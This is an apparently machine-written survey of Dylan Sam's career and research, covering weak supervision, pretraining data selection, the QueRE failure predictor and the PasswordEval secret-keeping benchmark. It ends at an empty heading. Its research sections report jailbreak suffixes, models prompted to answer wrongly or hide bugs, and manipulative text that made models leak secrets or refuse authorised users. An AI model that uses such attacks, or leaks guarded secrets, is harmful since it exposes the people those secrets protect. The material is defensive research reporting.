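# Dylan Sam's career and research in machine learning and AI safety

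## Education, positions and collaborators

Dylan Sam is a machine learning researcher and member of technical staff at OpenAI, where he works on safety. He is also a mentor at MATS, a fellowship that pairs people starting out in AI safety research with professional researchers. According to his MATS mentor profile (*Dylan Sam*, online by May 2026), he curates safer training data and monitors models for harmful behaviour. He studied at Brown University before taking his PhD in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, where Zico Kolter advised him.

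Until about 2023, Sam mostly wrote about how to train models when good labels are scarce. Since then, he has mostly written about what text to train language models on, how to predict when they will fail, and how to make them safe. Training data matters in both periods, so it helps to know a few training terms before reading about his career.

### Terms

Sam began his research career working on weak supervision, which means training a model on labels from cheap, error-prone sources. A label gives the answer for one training example, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or a diagnosis for an X-ray. A model learns from thousands or millions of labeled examples, adjusting until its answers mostly match the labels, but having people label them carefully is slow and expensive. A cheaper source might be a keyword test that labels an email "spam" if it contains the words "free money" and gives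 no label otherwise. That test will often be wrong, and a second keyword test may be wrong about the same emails, so two "spam" labels can be weaker evidence than they seem.

Language models learn in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a very large corpus of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the next word is the answer. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a paper on how text about AI affects the models that learn from it, notes that pretraining typically uses most of the computing power and data that go into a modern language model. The result is a base model, which continues a text fluently but has no settled habit of answering questions or refusing dangerous ones.

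Post-training covers the later stages of training, in which developers teach the base model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Finetuning is a looser term for any further training of an existing model, usually on far less data than pretraining used. It includes much of post-training, as well as cases like a law firm training a finished model further on its own contracts.

The order of training stages matters for Sam's later work. Developers usually teach refusal late, after the model has learned most of what it knows. *Alignment Pretraining* cites 2025 work by Ji and colleagues on "alignment elasticity", a tendency of language models to resist further training and revert toward behaviour learned in pretraining. If the effect is general, what a model learns in pretraining is hard to undo, so it makes sense to consider safety before post-training starts.

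### Brown University

Sam studied mathematics and computer science at Brown, where Stephen Bach was his advisor. The oldest paper in his own list of publications, from 2020, is about clustering "spectral fingerprints" in cheminformatics, the use of computing on chemical data. He wrote it with Brenda Rubenstein for a workshop on machine learning for molecules.

By 2021 Sam was working on weak supervision, his first real research topic. His undergraduate honours thesis that year, *Learning from Dependent Weak Supervision Sources*, deals with sources that make their mistakes together, like the two keyword tests. He also co-wrote two papers on weak supervision published that year at AISTATS and ICML, both major machine learning conferences. Alessio Mazzetto is the first author of both, and Bach and Eli Upfal are co-authors. That is a lot of published research for an undergraduate, though the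 author order suggests that Sam contributed to these projects more than he led them.

Ryan Alimo, Sam and three others presented a third paper from 2021, *Automated Data Accountability for the Mars Science Laboratory*, at an aerospace conference. The Mars Science Laboratory is the NASA mission that put the Curiosity rover on Mars, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California runs it. Sam was a research intern at JPL at some point, and this paper is the best evidence of when. The work must have been under way by early 2021, so he was probably still at Brown.

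### Carnegie Mellon

Sam's PhD was in Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning Department, which the university founded in 2006 and describes as the first academic department of its kind in the world. Two versions of his personal website describe different stages of the PhD. In one, he is a fourth-year student and a student researcher at Google Research. In the other, he is a final-year student already working on safety research at OpenAI. The fourth-year text is older, even though the copy containing it has the later save date, because it lists Google Research as a current job and the final-year version lists it as a past one.

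If Sam went straight from Brown to Carnegie Mellon in autumn 2021, his fourth year was 2024–25 and his fifth was 2025–26. This is an inference, since neither of his descriptions of himself gives a starting year, but it is consistent with MATS describing his PhD as complete by May 2026. Older biographies that call him a "Carnegie Mellon PhD student" are therefore out of date.

Sam's thesis title and defence date are not known, though he had finished his PhD by May 2026 at the latest. *Ph.D. Dissertations, Carnegie Mellon University*, a list of machine learning theses reposted on another website in June 2026, has six entries for 2026 and none under his name. The list may simply be out of date, since such lists tend to lag behind defences and the reposted copy may predate June.

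Two awards helped pay for Sam's doctorate: a Graduate Research Fellowship from the US government's National Science Foundation (NSF) and an ARCS Scholarship from a private American foundation that supports science students. Sam names both in the older text but only the NSF fellowship in the newer one.

The older text lists internships at Amazon AWS (Amazon's cloud computing business), the Bosch Center for AI, MIT and JPL. The newer one omits MIT and adds Google Research and Gray Swan AI, an AI security company, as past positions. Gray Swan's absence from the older text suggests that Sam had not yet started there when he wrote that fourth-year description.

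There is less evidence about the other positions. In 2022 Sam published a workshop paper on self-supervised learning (training in which the data supplies its own answers, as in pretraining) with Min Bai, Tristan McKinney and Li Erran Li. None of the three appears on any of his other papers from 2020 to 2023. This would be consistent with an internship, but his publication list does not link the paper to an employer. The MIT and Bosch positions came before the older text, but they cannot be dated more precisely. His research at Google and at Gray Swan, on choosing pretraining data and on how models behave, dates from the later part of his PhD.

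His description of his interests also changed. In the older text, he said he wanted large models to "behave in ways that we expect" and wrote about weak supervision and "interpretable domain knowledge" in the past tense. In the newer one, he says his research is about making language models safer.

### Zico Kolter

Kolter, Sam's advisor, earned a PhD in computer science at Stanford in 2010, spent two years as a postdoctoral fellow at MIT and then joined Carnegie Mellon. He has headed its Machine Learning Department since 15 June 2024. When the university announced his appointment, it described much of his research as an effort to make deep learning safer, more robust and more modular.

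Robustness here means that a model keeps giving the right answer when someone tampers with its input. OpenAI (2024) credits Kolter with the first methods for building deep learning models with guaranteed robustness. In 2023 his team also built a system that automatically generated suffixes, strings of text added to the end of a question. With the right suffix, language models answered dangerous questions that their safeguards should have blocked. The researchers hoped the result would show how vulnerable systems like ChatGPT were to automated attacks.

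Kolter's lab also studies how training data shapes a model, which is closer to Sam's later work. "We don't even know the data we use to train models in many cases," Kolter said when he took over the department. He argued that different training choices can lead to vastly different behaviour later.

Outside the university, Kolter lists roles as co-founder and chief technical advisor of Gray Swan AI, chief expert at Bosch, and member of OpenAI's board of directors. He joined the board and its Safety and Security Committee on 8 August 2024.

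Since OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation's board but oversees safety and security practices at both organisations, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. At the time of the reorganisation, he was the only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board, where he is a non-voting observer. An Associated Press interview with him, published in Fortune (2025), described the committee as a panel of four with the authority to halt the release of new AI systems it finds unsafe.

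He still held the post in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation identified him as the committee's chair in its announcement of a new member, Paul Christiano. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center.

### Collaborators

Sam and Kolter wrote *Losses over Labels*, a 2023 paper on weak supervision, without other co-authors. Most of Sam's research is done in larger groups, with a few recurring collaborators.

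Rattana Pukdee was Sam's main collaborator in the earlier period. They wrote three papers together that appeared in 2023, on spreading weak labels from example to example, training models under constraints that come from explanations, and building expert knowledge into a type of neural network that estimates its own uncertainty. Sam's publication list marks both their names with an asterisk on all three, which usually indicates equal contribution. Maria-Florina Balcan and Pradeep Ravikumar joined them on the first two, and Kolter on the second and third.

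Pratyush Maini and Sachin Goyal were Sam's most important collaborators in the later period. They are listed first and second on *Safety Pretraining* (2025), a paper on changing the pretraining data so that a language model learns safe behaviour from the start. Sam is third of ten authors, and Kolter is last. The project was close to Maini and Goyal's own research, as their thesis titles show. Both finished PhDs at Carnegie Mellon in 2025, Maini with *Responsible and Efficient Use of Web-Scale Data for Training Foundation Models* and Goyal with *From scaling efficiently to re-thinking pretraining of foundation models*. A foundation model is a large model that other people adapt to many uses. Sam was an important contributor to *Safety Pretraining*, but it was a group project, and the author order is a reason not to treat safety pretraining as his idea.

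Alexander Robey and Andy Zou, who are also on the paper, are the most relevant collaborators for Sam's work on language-model safety. The remaining authors are Yash Savani, Yiding Jiang, Matt Fredrikson and Zachary Lipton. Robey, Savani and Kolter worked on another 2025 paper, *Antidistillation Sampling*, without Sam.

### OpenAI and the MATS fellowship

Sam joined OpenAI before finishing his doctorate, as the final-year version of his website shows. The exact month is unclear, but he was there by May 2026. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*, a page for prospective fellows, still listed him as a member of technical staff in October 2026.

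That page describes a MATS "stream", a group of mentors who take on fellows together. It lists eighteen mentors from OpenAI, including Sam, although MATS calls the list tentative. Fellows work in the San Francisco Bay Area on projects that fit into their mentors' ongoing research, and most work closely with one or two mentors. MATS expects each fellow to complete something substantial, such as a paper, a dataset or a tool good enough for real use.

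MATS lists Sam under two subjects, "Alignment Training Methods" and "AI Control and Monitoring". The first covers ways of training a model to behave as its developers intend, and his work on data fits there. Control researchers look for ways to keep an AI system from doing damage even if its training has failed to make it trustworthy, and monitoring means watching what the system does, or the reasoning it writes before answering, for signs of trouble. One sample project in the stream is an evaluator that approves or denies a coding agent's requests for wider permissions. Another combines data poisoning, the planting of bad examples in training data, with synthetic data and pretraining, and is the closest of the sample projects to Sam's published research.

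Tomek Korbak, another of the mentors, has a similar history. He led a 2023 project on bringing human preferences into pretraining, and now works at OpenAI on monitoring AI agents. *Alignment Pretraining* cites both that project and the one by Maini, Goyal, Sam and their co-authors as earlier attempts to address a model's behaviour during pretraining.

Sam also has his own MATS stream, separate from the team's. The projects he offers to supervise there all concern training data, including the question of when training on some harmful text makes a model safer.

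## Learning from unreliable labels and expert knowledge

Weak supervision usually begins with an expert writing labelling rules, like the keyword tests for spam, that vote on some examples and abstain on the rest. An algorithm combines the votes on each example into one best guess, called a pseudolabel, and a model trains on the pseudolabels as if they were real labels.

*Losses over Labels* (Sam and Kolter, 2022) gives the example of a rule that labels a restaurant review "positive" whenever the word "delicious" appears. Such a rule gives no label to most reviews, but the final model must label every review. The model can also learn to use other words that tend to appear alongside "delicious", which can make it more useful than the rules used to train it.

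### Why dependence between rules matters

Suppose three rules vote on whether an email is spam, and half of all emails are spam. Rule 1 is right 80% of the time and votes yes. Rules 2 and 3 are each right 70% of the time and vote no. Assume each rule is equally accurate on spam and on other email.

Rule 1 votes yes on 80% of spam and 20% of other email, so its yes vote moves the odds of spam from 1:1 to 4:1. The two no votes come from rules that are each right 70% of the time, so each multiplies the odds by 3/7. If the rules make their mistakes independently, the odds are 4 × 3/7 × 3/7 = 36/49, or a probability of about 42%, so the best guess is that the email is not spam.

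Suppose instead that rule 3 copies rule 2. Its vote then adds no information, so the odds of spam are 4 × 3/7 = 12/7, or a probability of about 63%, and the best guess changes to spam. The votes on this email are the same in both cases, but the votes on a thousand emails could distinguish them, because a copy would always vote the same way as the original.

According to *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models* (2021), an independent workshop paper, rules often depend on each other, for example because they use similar inputs. The right pattern of dependence is hard to specify, so popular software libraries commonly ignore these dependencies.

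### The 2021 guarantees

Both of Sam's 2021 papers on weak supervision deal with dependent rules, which can make the same mistakes. *Semi-Supervised Aggregation of Dependent Weak Supervision Sources With Performance Guarantees* (Mazzetto, Sam and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of finding firetrucks in pictures of vehicles. One rule labels any truck a firetruck, and another labels anything with wheels a firetruck, so both mislabel an ordinary truck.

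A majority vote can be less accurate than any of the rules it combines. Suppose three rules are each wrong on 30% of images, and every mistake is shared by exactly two of them. The majority is then wrong on 45% of images. Mazzetto and colleagues also proved that if only the rules' error rates are known, no way of combining their votes can guarantee a lower error than the best single rule.

The method uses a small labelled set only to estimate each rule's error rate. It measures how often each pair of rules disagrees on unlabelled images, which are plentiful. In a yes-or-no task, exactly one of two disagreeing rules is wrong, so the disagreement rate limits how often both can be wrong together.

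The next step is to calculate the worst case. With three rules there are eight possible patterns of right and wrong answers on an image. A linear program (a standard kind of optimisation problem) gives each pattern a probability, making the majority wrong as often as possible while still matching the measured error and disagreement rates. For three rules that are each wrong 30% of the time, the formula in the paper gives these results:

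| How often each pair disagrees | Worst-case error of the majority |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 30% | 45% |
| 40% | 30% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 60% | 0% |

If the rules disagree only a little, the majority vote's maximum possible error is higher than if they always agree. The majority is certain to beat a single rule only when each pair of rules disagrees on more than 40% of images. The algorithm calculates the maximum error for many small groups of rules and keeps the group with the lowest.

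The researchers tested the method on 45 tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of animal apart. The rules were detectors for attributes such as stripes or flippers, trained on other animals. On the nine tasks with the weakest rules, the best version of the method was 85.5% accurate. The Dawid-Skene model, a standard model from 1979 that assumes independence, reached 80.0%, and a majority vote reached 55.9%. On the hardest tasks, the lead over Dawid-Skene averaged about 15 points across all the sizes of labelled set they tried.

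The advantage disappeared on easier tasks. The researchers sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty, and Dawid-Skene did slightly better in three. Assuming independence seems to do little harm when the rules are good.

*Adversarial Multiclass Learning under Weak Supervision with Performance Guarantees* (Mazzetto, Cousins and colleagues, 2021) deals with tasks that have more than two possible answers, where the earlier method fails because two rules that disagree can both be wrong. The paper instead considers complete labellings of the unlabelled data. Each labelling implies an error rate for every rule, and it is feasible if those rates are close to the ones measured on the small labelled set. The aim is to find the model that does best on whichever feasible labelling is worst for it. Training repeatedly uses a linear program to find that labelling for the current model, then adjusts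 the model slightly to do better on it.

The margin for counting as close shrinks as the number of labelled images grows. With five rules, 500 unlabelled images and 100 labelled ones, the paper's formula allows each rule's error rate to be off by about 18 percentage points in either direction, to be 95% sure of including the true labelling. With 300 labelled images, the margin is still about 12 points.

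These margins matter because the guarantee only limits how much higher the trained model's expected error can be than that of the best model of the same type. This limit depends on the "diameter" of the feasible set, meaning how far apart two feasible labellings can be, plus terms for overfitting and chance. If the rules exclude very little, the diameter is large and the limit can be too loose to be useful. The guarantee also doesn't help if no model of the chosen type performs well. The proof that training converges requires a convex loss, so it doesn't cover training a deep neural network end to end.

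Weak rules also caused problems in practice. In one experiment, the rules were classifiers trained on other styles of image, such as photographs or clip art. They did not narrow down the possible labellings enough to train logistic regression, a fairly simple model, so Mazzetto and colleagues left out its results. A weighted average of the rules needed less information, and it still beat the best single rule on quick sketches.

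### Turning rules into losses

Sam's next papers on the subject were published in 2023, though two had appeared online in 2022. In *Losses over Labels*, Sam and Kolter questioned whether weak supervision needs pseudolabels. A pseudolabel records the rules' votes but not the reasons for them, even when those reasons are easy to identify, as with a rule that looks for a keyword.

They turned each rule directly into a loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce. In the simplest version, the loss penalizes the model for disagreeing with each rule that did not abstain. They proved that this version adds nothing new, because it is equivalent to training on a soft majority vote, in which one yes and two noes become a one-third chance of yes.

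The improvement comes from a second penalty, based on the features a rule uses. A rule that checks for "delicious" depends on that one word, so the model should also become more likely to predict "positive" when the word is present. A rule with only yes-or-no outputs has no built-in measure of how sensitive it is to a word, so to compare it with the model, Sam and Kolter treated each word as present with some probability and took the rule's average vote, which rises in step with the probability of "delicious". The penalty applies only when the model's sensitivity to the word is less than a chosen fraction of the rule's.

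They tested the method on five text tasks from WRENCH, a public benchmark for weak supervision. It was the most accurate on three, but on Yelp reviews it scored 75.9%, against 81.0% for the best alternative. The gains were larger when unlabelled text was scarce. On AG News, a news classification task, it scored 83.4% with the full training set, against 82.7% for Snorkel, a widely used weak supervision system. With only 100 unlabelled examples, it scored 63.2% against Snorkel's 54.7%, and it was the most accurate method on all five tasks. This makes sense, since other methods have to learn which words matter from the data.

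The method did worse on images. It scored 77.9% at telling raccoons from rats, while Snorkel scored 94.9%. A variant that used Snorkel's weights for the rules reached 96.4%, so the basic method probably did worse mainly because it treats good and bad rules alike.

### Spreading labels over a graph

Another way to learn from a few labels is to assume that similar examples have the same label. Label propagation, an algorithm from 2002, links similar examples in a graph and fixes the known labels. It then chooses scores for the other examples that minimise the sum of w(f − g)² over all links, where f and g are the scores of the two linked examples and w is the link's weight. Each unlabelled example gets the weighted average of its neighbours' scores.

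Label propagation often can't reach most of the data. In *Label Propagation with Weak Supervision* (2022), Pukdee, Sam and colleagues started with 100 labelled examples, and plain propagation reached only 12% of the training data on a set of YouTube comments. Labelling rules can vote on isolated examples, but nothing makes their votes consistent across similar examples.

To combine the two, the researchers added an extra node to the graph for each vote, called a "dongle" node, and linked it to the example being labelled. Suppose a comment has two neighbours labelled spam, each with a link of weight 1, and a rule votes "not spam" with a link of weight 0.7. The comment's spam score is 2/(2 + 0.7), or about 0.74. The weight of a vote's link can be the rule's estimated accuracy, or it can vary from one example to another.

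They also proved a bound on the error that grows with the number of steps from the nearest labelled example. The bound also depends on how often linked examples have different true labels and how accurate the rules are. If the examples at a given distance have more links back toward the labelled data than outward, errors further out have little influence on them.

On the YouTube task, a model trained on the combined labels was 90.3% accurate, compared with 87.4% for Snorkel with the same 100 labels and 82.0% for plain propagation. Some version of the method came first on each of the four tasks compared, but no single version won on all of them, so choosing the best version for each task makes the method look slightly better than it is. More accurate pseudolabels didn't always produce a more accurate model. On YouTube, the version with the most accurate pseudolabels (89.5%) produced a final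 model that was only 87.8% accurate.

### Restricting how a model reaches its answers

An expert who has no labels to offer may still know something about how a model should reach its answers. For example, earlier researchers had penalised a skin-cancer classifier for relying on irrelevant image patches. Such penalties sometimes improved accuracy, but there was no theory of why until Pukdee, Sam and colleagues supplied one in *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (2023).

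A typical constraint in their paper concerns the model's input gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. An expert might require one feature to have more influence than another. The constraint rules out models that break it, so finding a good one takes fewer labelled examples.

For linear models, expert knowledge can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose the expert knows the direction of the right gradient to within 0.1 radians (about six degrees), and the data has a thousand features and is spread evenly in all directions. The part of the error bound that reflects the number of candidate models then shrinks about tenfold. Because that part is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, the same reduction without the expert would take about a hundred times as many labelled examples.

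The constraint may also rule out the good models. This risk matters more as labels accumulate, because the benefit of a constraint shrinks toward zero while a bad one can still do harm.

The obvious way to apply a constraint is to add a penalty for breaking it, but in the experiments, computing the gradients for that penalty took about 2.5 times as long as for the ordinary loss. Pukdee and colleagues therefore alternated between two steps. They first found a "teacher" model that stayed close to the current one while respecting the constraint, then trained a new model on the real labels and the teacher's predictions for unlabelled examples. Only the teacher, which can be a smaller model, needs the slow gradient calculation.

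They tested this on YouTube comments and Yelp reviews, using the approximate gradient of a single labelling rule as the constraint. For most labelled set sizes, the method was more accurate than ordinary training, a direct penalty, or self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. In simulations, the advantage was clearest when labels were scarce.

*Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors* (Sam, Pukdee and colleagues, 2024) treats expert knowledge, such as rules of physics or medical knowledge, as a preference instead of a strict limit. Before training, the method gives higher probability to networks that fit this knowledge.

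### Where the methods fail

These methods need few labels because they rely on other assumptions. The 2021 guarantees assume that the small labelled set resembles the unlabelled data. If someone has labelled only easy images, the rules will look more accurate than they are, and the true labelling may not be among the feasible ones. A very small set can also produce error rates that are impossible given the observed disagreements, in which case the AISTATS method skips that group of rules.

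*Losses over Labels* has no protection against copied rules. In the email example, its basic loss pulls the model toward predicting a one-third chance of spam, whether or not rule 3 is a copy. The second penalty can make a bad rule more harmful, since it pushes the model to use the rule's keyword even if the word is misleading.

Like its competitors, the method also needs some labelled data for choosing its settings. WRENCH sets aside 10% of the data for this, which Sam and Kolter acknowledge is often enough to train an ordinary supervised model. They repeated the tests with as few as 10 labelled examples per class, which is a fairer test of weak supervision, and their method still did about as well as the others or better.

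Label propagation fails when similar examples have different labels. Pukdee and colleagues measured similarity using features from pretrained models, so the graph may link examples that differ in ways those features don't capture. Their error bound also assumes that the examples with outward links have errors roughly typical of their ring. Using the bound requires estimating how accurate the rules are and how smooth the graph is, which generally takes more labels.

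Explanation constraints depend on the expert being right, and a biased constraint can produce a discriminatory model. An expert's comments on particular examples also imply nothing about new examples unless the comments follow a pattern that a model can learn.

In the newer description on his website, Sam lists "aligning models with weak supervision" alongside his later safety research, without saying that one led to the other. *Safety Pretraining* also uses cheap labels, training a harm classifier on labels that a language model wrote.

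## Choosing training data and predicting model failures

By 2025 Sam's research had moved from labels to language models. Pretraining these models requires no labels, but someone still has to choose the text. That year he was first author of papers on how to choose it, how to predict when a model's answer is wrong, and whether models can keep information secret.

### Measuring similarity between texts

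Curators of pretraining data measure how similar texts are mainly to remove near-duplicates and to find more text like the sources they already trust, such as Wikipedia. Some also look for text that resembles the tests a model will face. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions.

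Researchers usually measure how similar two texts are with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with close embeddings count as similar. Developers built most embedding models for other uses, such as search, so Sam, Chakrabarti and colleagues asked whether they suit selecting pretraining data (*Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining*, 2025). Sam did this work as an intern at Google Research.

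The researchers compared five kinds of embedding. Three came from existing models: BERT, the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), and Gecko, a newer model designed for search. The other two came from a small language model they trained on the Pile, a public corpus drawn from many sources.

For the simpler of these two, the researchers averaged the lists of numbers that a language model stores for the tokens (words or parts of words) in a text. This ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same embedding. For the other, they ran the text through the whole model and averaged the numbers in its last layer.

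They then tested the embeddings in three ways. The first test used the pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. If two texts are alike in a way that matters for pretraining, a partly trained model should predict them about equally well. The researchers grouped similar texts into clusters, then divided the variance of the loss across the whole corpus by the average variance within a cluster. Random clusters score 1, and a score of 2 means that the average variance within clusters is half the overall variance. Both embeddings from the small model scored well above the existing models, and Gecko did no better than the older ones.

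The second test was whether texts in a cluster came from the same source. If 40 of 50 texts come from Wikipedia, for example, the cluster is 80% pure. The small model's embeddings did best again. Gecko came third, so a failure to tell sources apart can't explain its poor result on the loss test.

For the third test, the researchers grouped texts into clusters in which no two were further apart than a set distance, and kept only the text nearest the centre of each cluster. This left 200 billion tokens, about a fifth of the Pile. They trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) three times on each selection and scored it on 23 tasks. The last column below leaves out LAMBADA, a task in which the model must supply the last word of a passage.

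| How the text was selected | Average score | Average without LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 51.92 | 53.31 |
| USE | 52.85 | 53.89 |
| BERT | 53.07 | 53.91 |
| Averaged tokens | 53.13 | 54.12 |
| Gecko | 53.30 | 53.91 |
| Small model's last layer | 53.83 | 54.74 |

Every embedding beat random selection, though by less than two points. Gecko ranks second only because of LAMBADA, where it scored 40.1 against 21.4 for random selection. Without that task, averaged tokens come second, even though they require far less computation than the other embeddings.

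The comparison is limited to one corpus and one size of final model. The existing embedding models processed only the first 512 tokens of each 1,280-token sequence, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Keeping one text per cluster also removes near-duplicates, whichever embedding is used, and some of the gain may come from that.

Later work supports using embeddings that need little compute for some tasks. DatologyAI's *Luxical* (2025) describes an embedding model based on counts of short token sequences. A filter built on it processed text more than ten times as fast as a popular filter built on a BERT-like model, and language models trained on the text each filter selected were about equally good.

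Plain similarity falls further behind a learned selector when curators are very selective. Fan and Jaggi (2026), in *DAiSy*, compared it with a selector that learns throughout training which texts help the model most. When each method kept a quarter of the text it considered, similarity averaged 51.6% on eight tasks and the learned selector 52.4%. When each kept one part in 64, the averages were 51.8% and 54.1%. Similarity also failed on a corpus in six languages. In one run, Chinese made up half the corpus but only 0.1% of the text that similarity selected.

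The choice of embedding model also still matters. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on pairs of similar texts before removing near-duplicates from a web corpus. One had a false positive rate above 40% among the pairs it rated most similar. This is good evidence for Sam's view that curators should test embeddings on the task they will be used for.

Removing similar text isn't always the best way to choose data, either. In *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on different selections of web text. Selecting for diversity averaged 48.9% on general tasks, compared with 47.7% for random selection and 50.2% for a standard quality filter. The diverse selection did better than the quality filter on code, probably because the filter had removed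 too much text about programming.

### Predicting wrong answers

Many of the most capable language models are available only through an interface that shows their outputs but not their inner workings. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) asked how well an outsider could tell when such a model was wrong. An earlier version of the paper had "self-queries" in its title.

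Their method, QueRE, first records the model's most likely answer to a question. It then gives the model about 50 follow-up questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?", each in a separate prompt with the original question and answer. For each follow-up, QueRE records the probability that the model would reply "yes" instead of "no". It adds measures of the model's confidence before and after the model receives its own answer and, on multiple-choice questions, the probability of each option.

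A linear predictor gives each of these numbers a weight and adds them up. The researchers set the weights using questions for which they already knew whether the model's answer was right. The approach resembles Sam's earlier work on labelling rules, since each reply is a weak clue and several may repeat the same information, but it doesn't require anyone to decide in advance whether a "yes" suggests that the model's answer is right.

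When an interface doesn't reveal probabilities, an outsider can estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly. The researchers proved that with n labelled examples and k samples per follow-up question, the error in the weights shrinks at the rate 1/√n + √n/k, so k has to grow faster than √n for the second term to approach zero. In an experiment with GPT-3.5, estimating the probabilities by sampling made little difference to the results.

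The researchers measured success with AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. They compared QueRE with two methods that need more access. One uses the model's internal activity at the last token, and the other uses its probabilities for every possible next token. The results for LLaMA3-70B, the largest open model they tested, were:

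| Task | QueRE | Better of the two methods with more access |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (open-ended facts) | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| DHate (recognising hate speech) | 0.79 | 1.00 |

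QueRE was much better on open-ended questions, but barely better than guessing on WinoGrande and clearly worse on hate speech. It also did less well with OpenAI's models on Natural Questions. For GPT-4o-mini it scored 0.68, slightly below the 0.70 from checking how consistently the model answered when asked ten times. On programming problems, QueRE scored 0.79 for the same model, while the next-best method scored 0.56.

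In one experiment, the researchers replaced the follow-up questions with unrelated text, and the predictions were usually worse but still useful. The replies seem to carry information about whether an answer is right even when they aren't sensible reports about it. The results therefore may not mean that language models can recognize their mistakes and report them when asked.

Sam and his co-authors also tested whether QueRE could detect altered models. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini a system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message) telling them to answer questions wrongly or hide bugs in code. QueRE distinguished the wrong-answer versions from normal ones with 87% accuracy for GPT-3.5 and 93% for GPT-4o-mini. On code, its accuracy was 99% and 100%, respectively. A harmless instruction to be "helpful and cautious" left the replies almost unchanged, and a predictor could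 tell the two versions apart with only 54% accuracy, so small changes to a prompt need not cause false alarms.

The method could also reveal when a company secretly supplies a cheaper model than the one it advertises. QueRE scored 0.998 at distinguishing GPT-4o-mini from three other models. It also distinguished versions of the same LLaMA3 model that stored their numbers with different precision. Lowering precision is a common way to save computing resources.

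These are easier problems than finding an unknown flaw in an unfamiliar model. The detector learns from labelled examples of normal and altered behaviour, and the alterations came from prompts, not from training. Predicting whether an answer is right also takes labelled data, though a predictor can sometimes work on a new task, as when one trained on SQuAD scored 0.90 on Natural Questions. With LLaMA3-8B on SQuAD, asking all 50 extra questions took 0.89 seconds per example, but asking five to ten took about 0.17 seconds and the predictor still scored around 0.90.

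### Keeping a secret

Companies increasingly want language models to handle private data, such as medical or financial records. Such a model must grant a request from some people and refuse the same request from others. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability with a benchmark called PasswordEval. Sam was working with both Carnegie Mellon and Gray Swan AI at the time.

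Each of the 500 scenarios has a system prompt containing a secret and a password. The prompt might instruct the model to reveal a dish's secret ingredient only to someone who gives the right phrase, and never to reveal the phrase itself. The researchers used GPT-4o to write the scenarios, each with one request that includes the password and one that omits it or gets it wrong. They also showed the models an example of how to handle each case.

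A program checks the answers by searching them for the exact secret and password. If the user is unauthorised, neither may appear. If the user is authorised, the secret must appear but the password must not. Both scores matter, since a model that always refuses would get 100% with unauthorised users and 0% with authorised ones.

All seven models from OpenAI and Google withheld the secret from at least 99.8% of unauthorised users. They were less reliable at granting access, giving the secret to 82% to 95% of authorised users, although Sam and his co-authors describe denying access as the less reliable part in their discussion. Small open models made both kinds of error. Qwen-3 4B revealed the password to 36% of unauthorised users, and LLaMA-3 3B gave the secret to only 37% of authorised ones.

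Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, had no consistent advantage. OpenAI's o3 helped 90.2% of authorised users, but o4-mini, another reasoning model, helped 82.4%, slightly fewer than the 83.4% for GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model. Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off is fairer. Reasoning improved Qwen-3 14B from 88.6% to 91.6% with authorised users, but Qwen-3 8B got worse and leaked passwords much more often. The researchers limited reasoning models to 400 tokens per reply, which may have cut some off before they finished.

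A harder version requires two to ten passwords, given in order over several messages. In the unauthorised cases only one password is wrong, sometimes by a small misspelling, so counting the passwords isn't enough. Most models did worse as the number of passwords grew, and reasoning helped only slightly.

The researchers then added text designed to persuade or trick a model into ignoring its instructions. The most effective kind overall was a fixed piece of text added to every request, which cut Qwen-3 14B's success at withholding information from 94% to 15%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 100% to 40%. OpenAI's models still revealed nothing to unauthorised users, but most of them also began refusing authorised ones. GPT-4o helped only 38% of authorised users, while o3 still helped 90%. Whether these refusals are mistakes is debatable, since a correct password surrounded by manipulative text might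 reasonably look suspicious.

The reasoning text was often less secure than the final answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed a password to an unauthorised user in its answer, but the summary of its reasoning often did. In one example, Qwen-3 14B correctly refused a request, but it had written out both the secret and the password in its reasoning. OpenAI didn't make the reasoning of o3 or o4-mini available, so the researchers couldn't check it.

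They suggest hiding reasoning text from users in sensitive applications, or training models to keep secrets out of it. Developers could still monitor the hidden text. They also recommend the safer option of having ordinary software check the password and perhaps giving the model no access to the secret at all.

The PasswordEval scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. Some privacy decisions are also harder to make with a password check. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for cases in which one person's data could reach others through someone else, without the first person's knowledge or consent.

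## Building safety into pretraining

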